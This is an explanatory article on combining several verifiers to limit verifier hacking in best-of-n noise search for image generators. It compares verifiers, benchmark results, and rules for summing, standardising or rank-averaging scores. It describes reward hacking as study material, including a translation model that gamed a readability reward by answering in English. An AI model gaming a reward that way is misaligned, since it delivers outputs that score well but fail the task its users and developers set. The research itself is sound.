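# Combining several verifiers to limit verifier hacking in image and video generation

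## How searching over noise leads to verifier hacking

An image or video generator gives a different result each time it runs on the same prompt, because each run starts from fresh random noise. One way to get a better result from an existing generator is therefore to run it many times and keep the best output. At scale, an automatic scorer, called a *verifier*, chooses among the finished images or videos, called *candidates*. Every verifier makes mistakes, and a search through many candidates tends to find those mistakes. In *verifier hacking*, the search raises the verifier's score by exploiting its biases, while the results stop improving or get worse by the user's standards. One defence is a *verifier ensemble*, which combines the scores or rankings of two or more verifiers to decide which candidate to keep.

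### From noise to image

Most research on this problem uses diffusion models. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) to real images and train a neural network to remove it. They use many noise levels, from a faint grain to a level at which practically nothing of the image survives. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. The network estimates which direction leads towards a clean image, the sampler takes a step in that direction, and they repeat this at ever lower noise levels until an image is left. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt.

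Many samplers add no randomness after the start, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image. All the variation between candidates then comes from the starting noise, and some starting noises are better than others. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, a 2026 paper on prompt faithfulness, describes findings that some starting noises give images that fit the prompt even when the sampler steers only weakly towards it, while others give images that stray from the prompt even under strong steering. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points to related work in which the noises that get the content and composition right often sit in sparse regions of the noise space. A person can't tell which noises are good by looking at them, and in the plain version of the method, the only way to find out is to generate each image and score it.

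That takes compute, usually measured as the *number of function evaluations* (NFE), which is how many times the generator network runs. A sampler that calls the network 30 times per image uses 30 NFEs on each candidate, so 96 candidates take 2,880. Extra NFEs can also go toward more denoising steps for a single image, but the gains from that flatten after a few dozen steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether the extra compute would help more if used to find better noise.

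(NFE is a convenient unit but an incomplete one, since it leaves out the time the verifier takes. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, found that simple selection among finished images matches or beats several cleverer searches once one counts wall-clock time.)

### Three ways to search

Ma and colleagues divide the problem into a verifier and a search algorithm. The verifier takes an image, and optionally the prompt or class label, and returns one number. The search algorithm determines which noise to try. They compare three search algorithms.

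*Random search*, also known as best-of-n, is the simplest search method. It draws n independent noise samples, turns each into an image, scores all the images, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its only parameter is n, which ranged from 2 to 256 in the experiments.

*Zero-order search* starts from one random noise, the pivot. It generates a few neighbours at a fixed distance from the pivot, turns each into an image, scores the images, makes the best neighbour the new pivot, and repeats. This raises the verifier's score without computing any gradient, hence the name. More neighbours per round give a better estimate of the local best, and a larger distance lets the search cross the noise space faster. Many verifiers are differentiable, so the team also tried following the gradient back through the whole sampling process. Each round took roughly three times as much compute, and although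 the search converged faster at first, it had no significant advantage on ImageNet as the compute grew.

*Search over paths* branches partway through generation:

1. Denoise N starting noises down to some intermediate level.
2. Add M different doses of fresh noise to each of the N half-finished images, which takes them back up a little.
3. Denoise each branch by slightly more than step 2 added, score the results, and keep the top N.
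4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, then keep the best of the N finished images.

In the paper's settings, each round moves back 0.78 on the time scale and forward 0.81, a net advance of only 0.03. The verifiers work poorly on noisy images, so at each branch point the search takes one extra denoising step to predict the clean image and scores that prediction.

Those predictions can be wrong, and a search that discards a branch because of a wrong prediction cannot recover it. Newer methods therefore return to higher noise levels and try again. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, built a sampler of this kind and proved that, if its denoising and renoising moves match properly, it converges to the target distribution of images even when the intermediate scores are inaccurate. The proof defines this target using the score of the finished image, which it assumes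 is exact. Verifier hacking exploits errors in that final score, so the guarantee does not protect against it.

### The ImageNet result

The term "verifier hacking" comes from Ma and colleagues' first experiments, which used no text prompts. They ran random search on SiT-XL, a generator that makes small pictures of a requested class from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). They evaluated the results with two standard metrics, each computed over 50,000 generated images. The Inception Score rises when an image classifier recognises the pictures confidently. FID compares the statistics of the generated set with those of real photographs. Lower FID is better, and too little variety in the set raises it.

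As a proof of concept, they first selected images with the evaluation metrics themselves, and both metrics improved greatly. This isn't possible in practice, so they then used two verifiers that had not been built around the metrics. These were CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space and can therefore measure how close an image is to a class name, and DINO, a vision model with a classifier on top. For each image, the search kept the candidate that CLIP or DINO scored highest for the requested class.

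The Inception Score kept rising with more search, but past a certain amount, FID suddenly got worse. To find out why, the team measured precision (roughly, how many of the generated images look like plausible real ones) and recall (how much of the variety of real photographs the generated images cover). They found that precision rose while recall fell.

Their explanation is that the verifier scores each sample alone. If someone requests a thousand pictures of a husky, the search keeps the candidate for each picture that the classifier rates most likely to be a husky. If that is nearly always a head-on portrait, the set fills up with portraits and loses the huskies asleep or half hidden in snow, even though no single choice looks like a mistake. The run that selected by FID avoided this because it scored each batch by its effect on the statistics of the whole set.

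Ma and colleagues also partly attribute verifier hacking to random search, which can search the whole noise space and so converges quickly on whatever the verifier overrates. The two local algorithms, which stay near their starting points, somewhat reduced the loss of variety. But when the team increased the step size in zero-order search, FID started to rise again after about 1,000 NFEs.

Verifier hacking is named by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system in training finds behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer meant. Here the verifier takes the place of the reward, and the search that of training. The search can exploit a flaw in the verifier without representing the flaw or learning anything. Repeatedly preferring outputs with high scores is enough, as Wahi (2026) points out about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing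 Sight of the Task*.

ImageNet is a slightly odd founding example because the harm was a loss of variety across the set, while individual images improved as measured by precision. Someone who wants one picture for one prompt would never notice that loss. With text prompts, the harm also reaches single images. Ma and colleagues found that selecting for visual appeal made images match their prompts less well, and selecting for prompt match made them less appealing. Both problems are called verifier hacking, but they probably need different remedies. Combining several verifiers that each score one image at a time can help with the second problem, but it doesn't directly protect variety, for which the team suggests verifiers that score a whole set.

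### Why a larger n selects more error

A candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and the verifier's error. The search selects candidates using only this sum, so a candidate can rank highly because it is good or because the verifier overrates it.

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The best score among 10 candidates is then, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.51 among 100 candidates and 3.24 among 1,000. On average, half of this lead is quality and half is error in the candidate's favour, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general form of this result for language models, in which the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by an amount that grows with the number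 of candidates and the share of noise in the scores.

This case is fairly benign, because quality still rises with n. Whether that holds in other cases depends on how often the verifier makes very large errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit and the verifier's error is independent of quality. With bell-curve errors, quality keeps rising towards the limit. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, it levels off. With even heavier tails, it eventually falls back to that of a randomly picked candidate, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

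Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than choosing at random if the verifier's errors vary most among the poor candidates, because those candidates then supply most of the extreme scores. This can happen even when the errors follow a bell curve. The problem seems plausible for an aesthetic scorer that overrates stylised images that ignore the prompt, though Gui and colleagues tested language models and simulations, not image verifiers.

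Ordinary accuracy figures will not reveal the problem, because at n = 64 about half of the picks come from the top 1 percent of scores, where a verifier that is good on average can be bad. One simulated verifier in the same paper ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.828, yet more search made its results worse. A larger n always creates more chances for a scoring error to decide the pick, but results rarely got worse in the paper's real data, and only in code generation.

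How fast does the winning score itself grow? Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, measured it by brute force. They generated 500 images for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a standard test set, and scored every image with an aesthetic predictor, with CLIPScore (which measures prompt match) and with ImageReward (which predicts human preference). Then, for each k from 1 to 500, they drew k images at random, noted the best score, and repeated the draw ten times. For all three verifiers the average best score came out close to

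α log(k) + β,

where α and β are constants that differ from verifier to verifier. Each doubling of k therefore adds about the same amount. Going from 250 images to 500 buys no more than going from one to two did.

Their generator, Infinity-2B, is an autoregressive model that builds an image scale by scale, so the constants may not carry over to diffusion models. Some form of slow growth would be expected anyway. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution never exceeds √(2 log n). More importantly, the curve tracks the verifier's score, which is the sum of quality and error. A smooth climb in the score is therefore equally compatible with rising quality and with quality that stopped improving long ago.

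### Selection and fine-tuning

Developers can also fine-tune the generator using a verifier as the reward, which changes the generator's weights. Best-of-n selection does not change the weights, so it returns only images that the generator could have made without any search.

Searching over a small number of candidates limits verifier hacking. If an exploit appears in one candidate out of a million, a search over 100 candidates will return it at most once in 10,000 runs on average, however highly the verifier scores it. Wahi cites a more general bound on how far best-of-n can move the distribution of outputs from the original. Measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), the shift is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly with n and is about 3.6 for n = 100.

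Fine-tuning has no such built-in limit and can turn a kind of image the generator almost never made into its usual output. Ma and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues, who found that extensive fine-tuning on aesthetic or CLIP rewards can collapse a generator onto a single high-reward kind of image. Ma and colleagues saw nothing that drastic in their own searches. Selecting for one of the two qualities lowered the score on the other by only about 2 percent, and the chosen images stayed within the range of what the model had learned to produce. Selection is also easy to undo, because anyone who distrusts the verifier can rescore the same candidates with another one.

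Still, an image isn't necessarily good just because the generator could already make it. Generators make many bad images without any search, and a larger n reaches rarer bad images. The ImageNet result also shows that selected images can become less varied even when the generator is unchanged.

### The idea behind combining verifiers

Rescoring with another verifier is the basis of the defence. Suppose one candidate out of 100 gets the highest aesthetic score because its heavy stylisation happens to exploit a weakness of the aesthetic predictor. That weakness gives it no advantage with a verifier that compares the image with the prompt, so it will probably rank near the middle there, or lower if the stylisation has removed something the prompt asked for. If the two verifiers make different mistakes, an image that exploits one should get an ordinary score from the other, while a good image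 should score well on both.

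## Choosing which verifiers to combine

Two verifiers are more likely to make different mistakes if they receive different inputs, were trained on different data and use different networks. The common verifiers differ less in these respects than their names suggest, because most use some version of CLIP.

### Verifiers that use CLIP unchanged

The simplest verifier is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, which publishes large open image datasets. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, and the predictor takes a weighted sum of them to give a rating from 0 to 10. The predictor never receives the prompt. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), it was trained on two sets of human ratings, AVA (for photographs) and Simulacra (for generated images). People rated each picture separately, so the predictor learned what they like in general rather than which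 of several attempts at one prompt they would choose. Ma and colleagues point out that it often favours highly stylised images that stray from the prompt.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP encodes the two separately, and the score is the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors (how closely they point in the same direction), multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the metric for judging image captions. According to the paper, CLIP learned from 400 million image–caption pairs from the web.

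CLIP is poor at telling who is doing what to whom. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, say it tends to treat a prompt as a bag of words. The Winoground benchmark tests this with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". A scorer passes only if it matches both images and both captions correctly, which random scores would do one time in six. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that CLIPScore passed 7.8 percent of the time. CLIPScore therefore tends to overrate images that contain the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

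### Verifiers trained on human choices

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward each start from an existing image–text model, which their developers fine-tuned on choices people made between images for the same prompt. For PickScore and ImageReward, the predicted probability that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the actual choices as well as possible.

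In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users wrote a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. They trained PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP-H, a larger version of CLIP, on 583,747 of these examples. On new prompts, PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind. The aesthetic predictor got 56.8 percent, the same as random guessing under this scoring, which gives partial credit for ties. The team also noticed that PickScore often picks prettier images than plain CLIP-H does, and that these sometimes follow the prompt less faithfully.

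HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Wu and colleagues designed its training data to correct two biases in earlier datasets. Most of the images in those datasets came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so they used several kinds of generator and added real photographs. Users' prompts also heavily favour a few styles. In DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and images, 28.5 percent of prompts contain the word "artstation" and about 15 percent name the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts without most of the style words. Hired labellers then ranked the images, producing 645,090 training comparisons. Each ranking still combined prompt match and attractiveness into one judgement, so an attractive image could win despite omitting something the prompt asked for.

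Fine-tuning CLIP on preferences doesn't seem to fix its trouble with arrangement. PickScore passed 6.8 percent of the Winoground items and HPSv2 passed 4.0 percent, both below CLIPScore.

ImageReward is built on the image–text model BLIP rather than CLIP. It combines text and image features through cross-attention before computing a score, whereas CLIP compares separate text and image vectors. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested both models and report 65.14 percent accuracy with BLIP and 62.98 percent with CLIP. (Zhou and colleagues list ImageReward among the fine-tuned CLIP models in their introduction but call it BLIP-based when discussing their results.) Its training data consists of about 137,000 comparisons on DiffusionDB prompts. Trained annotators rated each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images by overall preference.

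An accuracy of 65 percent is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another, which was 65.3 percent on a separate set of prompts. ImageReward was more accurate than competing verifiers on the data its own developers collected, but its accuracy was only 61.1 percent on PickScore's test set, so a verifier's accuracy on its developers' data is a poor guide to how it will do on other people's prompts.

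### Verifiers that answer questions about the image

VQAScore asks a model whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes the model, CLIP-FlanT5, which joins CLIP's vision encoder to the language model FlanT5 and is fine-tuned on public question-answering datasets. It passed 46.0 percent of the Winoground items, far more than the CLIP scorers, although it still receives the image through a CLIP encoder. Because the question concerns only content, a faithful but ugly image can score highly. VQAScore can also have trouble separating close competitors. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), CLIP-FlanT5 distinguished between generators less well than GPT-4o did, though the two showed similar trends.

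LLaVA-OneVision is a general vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images in words. Riise and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt. According to *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), the model has a vision encoder called SigLIP and a small two-layer network that passes the visual features to a language model. SigLIP does much the same job as CLIP but is a separate model. In Riise and colleagues' setup, the VLM gives a yes-or-no verdict, so an image that barely satisfies the prompt counts as much as an excellent one.

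| Verifier | Uses the prompt | Training data | Network | Images it tends to overrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | No | Human ratings of single pictures | CLIP-L plus a weighted sum | Stylised images that stray from the prompt |
| CLIPScore | Yes | 400 million web image–caption pairs | CLIP-L | Right objects in the wrong arrangement |
| PickScore | Yes | 583,747 examples from users of a web app | Fine-tuned CLIP-H | Attractive images that miss part of the prompt |
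| HPSv2 | Yes | 645,090 comparisons by hired labellers | Fine-tuned CLIP-H | Attractive images with the wrong arrangement |
| ImageReward | Yes | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | Fine-tuned BLIP | Images with the wrong spatial layout |
| VQAScore | Yes | Public question-answering datasets | CLIP vision encoder plus FlanT5 | Faithful images that look poor |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | General image–text data, then prompt-match judgements | SigLIP plus a language model | Images that only just satisfy the prompt |

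Ma and colleagues' three-way ensemble of the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward therefore contains only two model families. The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore even use the same CLIP-L image encoder, so a detail that the encoder misses is lost to both. In a later experiment the team replaced ImageReward with PickScore, which left an ensemble made up entirely of CLIP models. (A later section deals with the statistical cost of such overlap.)

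### Which mistakes the verifiers share

Verifiers from the same family can still be good at different things. Zhou and colleagues list results on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs in which one image is better on a particular criterion. Excluding ties, the aesthetic predictor chose the image with fewer visual faults in 92.5 percent of pairs, but the image that fitted the prompt better in only 52.7 percent, barely above chance. CLIPScore reached 68.4 percent on visual faults and 59.5 percent on prompt fit. Each could plausibly make up for the other's weakness, at least when the user cares about both criteria.

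On safety, however, all four verifiers chose the unsafe image more often than the safe one. Again leaving out ties, CLIPScore chose the safer image in 33.3 percent of pairs, ImageReward in 38.7, HPSv2.1 (an updated HPSv2) in 41.3 and PickScore in 42.2. ImageReward did this poorly even though its annotators had rated harmlessness. An ensemble of the four would probably also choose the unsafe image more often.

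### What happens when a member ignores the task

A verifier can also harm the ensemble by measuring something the task doesn't need. T2I-CompBench is useful for testing this because it measures whether images match their prompts and gives no credit for beauty. Its six categories cover colours, shapes, textures, spatial relations, numbers of objects and complex combinations of these. Ma and colleagues ran random search on it with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, and 64 candidates for each image they kept. Riise and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on an extended version, T2I-CompBench++, with Infinity-2B and 195 candidates.

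| Study | Category | No search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble of the three | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Colour | 0.7692 | 0.7618 | 0.8009 | 0.8303 | 0.8204 | not tested |
| | Shape | 0.5187 | 0.5119 | 0.5722 | 0.6274 | 0.5959 | not tested |
| | Texture | 0.6287 | 0.5826 | 0.7005 | 0.7364 | 0.7197 | not tested |
| | Spatial | 0.2429 | 0.2593 | 0.2988 | 0.3151 | 0.3043 | not tested |
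| | Number | 0.6167 | 0.6159 | 0.6457 | 0.6789 | 0.6623 | not tested |
| | Complex | 0.3600 | 0.3472 | 0.3704 | 0.3810 | 0.3754 | not tested |
| Riise and colleagues | Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| | Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| | Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| | Number | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
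| | Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

In Ma and colleagues' results, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. They attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which had a third of the weight in every choice. That explanation seems right but incomplete. Searching with the aesthetic predictor alone gave worse results than no search in five of the six categories, but CLIPScore also did worse than ImageReward in every category and probably accounts for some of the loss. Testing an ensemble of only ImageReward and CLIPScore would separate the two explanations, but their table doesn't include one.

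The benchmark may also favour ImageReward on colour, shape and texture. It scores these with a BLIP model, and ImageReward is built on BLIP too, so the two may share some errors. However, ImageReward also beat the ensemble on spatial relations and number, which a separate object detector scores.

Human ratings collected by Kirstain and colleagues support the same conclusion. They generated several images per prompt, varying the noise and sometimes adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and used different scorers to choose among them. Raters preferred PickScore's choice to the generator's ordinary output 71.4 percent of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's choice 85.1 percent of the time. These rates suggest that choosing by aesthetic score was worse than not choosing. The added phrases may have made the predictor's choices worse by giving it more flattering styles to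 pick from.

The aesthetic predictor can still be worth including, for example when the user wants an attractive poster. The same ensemble also performs better on the broader DrawBench prompts (a later section gives the results).

### Adding a vision-language model

Riise and colleagues' figures largely repeat this pattern. ImageReward leads on colour, shape and texture, and searching with the aesthetic predictor is again no better than not searching in any category. The exception is spatial relations, where the ensemble scored 0.29, ahead of ImageReward at 0.27 and both other members, so a combination can apparently beat all of its parts. The evidence is thin, though, because the lead is only 0.02 and ImageReward beat the ensemble on spatial relations in Ma and colleagues' test.

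LLaVA-OneVision made a much bigger difference on spatial relations. It scored 0.36 on its own, 0.09 above ImageReward (Riise and colleagues' text gives the lead as 0.07, but their table implies 0.09). It could judge layout, and using it alone helped more than averaging three verifiers that mostly couldn't. It was only 0.01 ahead of ImageReward on number, and about 0.02 behind on colour, shape and texture.

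It is also expensive. Riise and colleagues measured the time and memory each verifier needs:

| Verifier | Time per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 1.6 GB |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19 ms | 1.6 GB |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 1.7 GB |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 500 ms | 15.3 GB |

Infinity-2B takes about 800 ms to generate an image, so generating 195 candidates one after another takes 156 seconds. Scoring them with all three lightweight verifiers adds about 11 seconds, and scoring them with the VLM adds about 98. With a slower generator, VLM scoring would take up a smaller share of the total time.

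Ranking all the candidates with ImageReward and sending only the best 20 to the VLM would save time. The VLM step would then take 10 seconds. But ImageReward is weak on spatial relations, so it may discard the only image with the right layout before the VLM scores it.

Riise and colleagues used the two verifiers in the opposite order, letting ImageReward break ties between images with the same VLM verdict. They did this because a VLM that can only answer yes or no leaves many images tied. If a third of the 195 candidates pass, for example, 65 tie for first place. With random search over the same number of candidates, the combination scored 0.84 on colour, 0.61 on shape, 0.75 on texture, 0.35 on spatial relations, 0.64 on number and 0.41 on complex prompts. It kept nearly all of the VLM's advantage on spatial relations and roughly matched ImageReward on colour, shape and texture. Riise and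 colleagues mention tie-breaking only for this experiment, so the gains over the VLM's earlier scores, such as 0.75 against 0.72 on texture, probably come from ImageReward.

This is a kind of ensemble, but ImageReward only breaks ties between images with the same VLM verdict. Riise and colleagues did not add the VLM to their averaged ensemble, so their results don't show how an average of all four verifiers would perform.

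Ties are common with other VLM judges too. GPT-4o chose a winner in only about a third of the safety pairs in MJ-Bench. It was right every time it did, but its accuracy was only 35.3 percent with ties counted as errors. LLaVA-Reward, a verifier by Zhou and colleagues, avoids ties by computing a continuous score from a VLM's internal activations instead of asking for a written verdict. It takes 0.35 seconds per evaluation, compared with 2.81 for VQAScore in the same test. On GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts and positions, the generator SDXL scored 0.645 overall when steered by LLaVA-Reward and 0.627 when steered by ImageReward. Combining LLaVA-Reward with ImageReward may add less variety than you would expect from their different networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-Reward on ImageReward's human annotations.

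### A rule for choosing members

Every verifier in the ensemble should measure something the task needs. When only faithfulness to the prompt matters, this excludes the aesthetic predictor, even if its mistakes differ from those of the other verifiers. The verifiers should also fail on different images, which is a reason not to combine PickScore with HPSv2, since both are CLIP models fine-tuned on overall preference and both do badly on arrangement. For prompts about layout or counting, the best-supported choice in these studies is a VLM with ImageReward as the tie-breaker. For colours and textures, ImageReward alone does about as well and takes a twentieth of the VLM's scoring time.

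Published averages don't show whether two verifiers meet the second condition, because verifiers with the same accuracy may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. A developer can check this with a small test by generating pairs of images for typical prompts, asking people which image in each pair suits the task better, and recording which pairs each verifier gets wrong. A verifier that is right about half the time isn't measuring what the task needs. If two verifiers get mostly the same pairs wrong, the developer should keep the more accurate one and look for a different verifier to combine with it.

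## Combining the scores into one choice

Once several verifiers have scored every candidate, the search needs a rule that turns the scores into one choice. A poor rule can let one verifier's scores determine nearly every choice, which loses much of the benefit of a carefully chosen ensemble.

An invented example shows how the common rules differ. Three verifiers have scored five candidates for the same prompt:

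| Candidate | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| B | 6.3 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| D | 5.8 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| E | 5.7 | 0.69 | 0.6 |

Candidate A is the exploit, a heavily stylised image that has lost much of what the prompt asked for. B comes second under every verifier. In the formulas below, sₖ(x) is verifier k's score for candidate x, K is the number of verifiers and n is the number of candidates.

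### Adding the scores

The simplest rule adds up the raw scores and keeps the candidate with the highest total:

S(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + s_K(x).

An advantage of adding the scores is that each candidate gets its total as soon as it is finished, regardless of the other candidates. In the example, this method picks A, with 8.62 against 8.36 for B. The aesthetic scores span 2.1 points and the CLIPScores only 0.18, so A's aesthetic lead outweighs its last place with both of the other verifiers.

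Real verifiers have the same problem. When Riise and colleagues kept the best of 390 images according to a single verifier, the average winning score rose by 1.13 points for the aesthetic predictor, 0.58 for ImageReward and 0.09 for CLIPScore. Searching on the raw sum of the three would therefore mostly select for aesthetic score. The raw sum also depends on the arbitrary scale of each verifier. If the aesthetic predictor gave ratings from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the raw sum in the example would pick D.

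*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much each score influences a sum of verifier scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between verifier k's score and the sum is σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of that verifier's scores and σ is that of the sum. With two verifiers whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable score and only 0.20 with the other.

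Adding scores together can have drastic effects when the sum is used to train a language model. One study trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. One of its outputs scored 0.99 for readability even though it was in English.

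Their remedy was to standardise each score before adding. For choosing an image, the corresponding rule is

Z(x) = (1/K) × [(s₁(x) − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + (s_K(x) − μ_K)/σ_K],

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of verifier k's scores across the candidates. Each uncorrelated verifier then has a correlation of 1/√K with the result, or about 0.58 for three verifiers. Shifting a verifier's scale or multiplying it by a positive number no longer changes the choice. In the translation test, an automatic judge preferred the Llama model trained this way to the untrained model 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for the model trained on the raw sum.

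In the example, B now has the highest score at 0.48, followed by C at 0.43 and D at 0.13. A falls to −0.40. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also standardises each reward for image generators and then adds them with equal weights. Its ablation study varied several other parts of the recipe but not the standardising, so it doesn't show how much that step contributed.

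Only the division by σₖ can affect which candidate wins, because subtracting the same mean from every candidate's score doesn't change their order. The rule is therefore equivalent to a sum in which each verifier's score is weighted by 1/σₖ, which causes two problems. The first is that a small σₖ may only mean that the candidates hardly differ. If all five CLIPScores lay between 0.700 and 0.704, standardising would make those trivial differences count as much as the real ones in ImageReward.

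The other is that an outlier changes the spread. Suppose A's aesthetic score were 9.5 instead of 7.8. A would still lose, but the aesthetic standard deviation would nearly double, which would shrink B's standardized aesthetic lead over C. The rule would then pick C, even though B's and C's scores had not changed.

### Averaging the ranks

Ma and colleagues avoided the scales altogether. Their ensemble ranks the candidates under each verifier and keeps the one with the highest average rank:

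R(x) = (r₁(x) + … + r_K(x)) / K,

where rₖ(x) is n for verifier k's favourite and 1 for the candidate it scores lowest. They gave the three verifiers equal weight and explained that the raw scores lie on very different scales. Riise and colleagues adopted the same rule so that they could compare their results with Ma's.

| Candidate | Aesthetic rank | CLIPScore rank | ImageReward rank | Sum | Average |
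|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.33 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3.33 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |

B wins again, and this time A's aesthetic score could be 7.8, 9.5 or 950 without changing any of the ranks. Ranks stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order, including nonlinear ones that would alter standardised scores.

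Choosing by average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a very old voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the Borda count for n candidates, in which each voter's favourite gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to 0. A candidate's points from each voter are one less than its rank, so both rules pick the same winner. The points also count head-to-head wins. B faces four rivals under each of three verifiers and wins 9 of those 12 comparisons. Its rank sum is also 12, and subtracting one point per verifier gives the same 9.

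Ranks also suit the way developers train many verifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method called GOPO, which is based on the premise that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has only learned which of two outputs is better. One can therefore trust the order of its scores but not their size. A gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference between some outputs and no difference between others.

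This seems somewhat overstated for PickScore and ImageReward. Their training formula ties the gap between two images' scores to a predicted probability, so a gap of 0.6 should mean that about 65 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring image. The gap's reliability depends on how accurate those predictions are for the images being compared, and a search is designed to find unusual images. The argument also doesn't cover the aesthetic predictor, which learned from numerical ratings.

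Verifiers that answer only yes or no need some care under this rule, because a single verdict on a borderline image can move it by half the length of that verifier's ranking. Tied candidates usually get the average of the ranks they occupy. If 65 of 195 candidates pass, each of them gets 163 and each of the others gets 65.5. The gap of 97.5 is half the number of candidates, and it stays at half however many pass.

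### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the margins between scores, so A's lead of 1.5 aesthetic points over B counts for one rank, and so does D's lead of 0.1 over E. In document search, where engines combine a keyword score with a score for meaning, *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that a weighted average of normalised scores outperformed reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each document's place in the two lists. Reciprocal rank fusion isn't quite the same as averaging ranks, and documents aren't images, but the result suggests that margins can carry useful information.

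A stranger weakness appears when more candidates arrive. Suppose the search generates two further images, F (5.5, 0.78, 0.1) and G (5.4, 0.77, 0.0). Both are worse than C under every verifier, so neither deserves to win. Yet the rank sums of the leaders change:

| Candidate | Rank sum among A–E | Rank sum among A–G |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 16 |
| C | 11 | 17 |
| D | 10 | 14 |
| A | 7 | 11 |

C now beats B, although neither image has changed. F and G score below both B and C on aesthetic score and ImageReward, so B and C each gain two ranks on each of those metrics. On CLIPScore, F and G fall between B and C, so C gains two ranks and B gains none. C's narrow CLIPScore lead of 0.04 is now worth three ranks instead of one.

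*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) lists this among the known drawbacks of using Borda points with language-model judges, along with the assumption that all steps between ranks are equally large. In image search, the choice between two good candidates can therefore depend on which bad ones the generator made. New candidates also affect standardised scores, because they change the standard deviations. In this case B stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.054 to 0.021.

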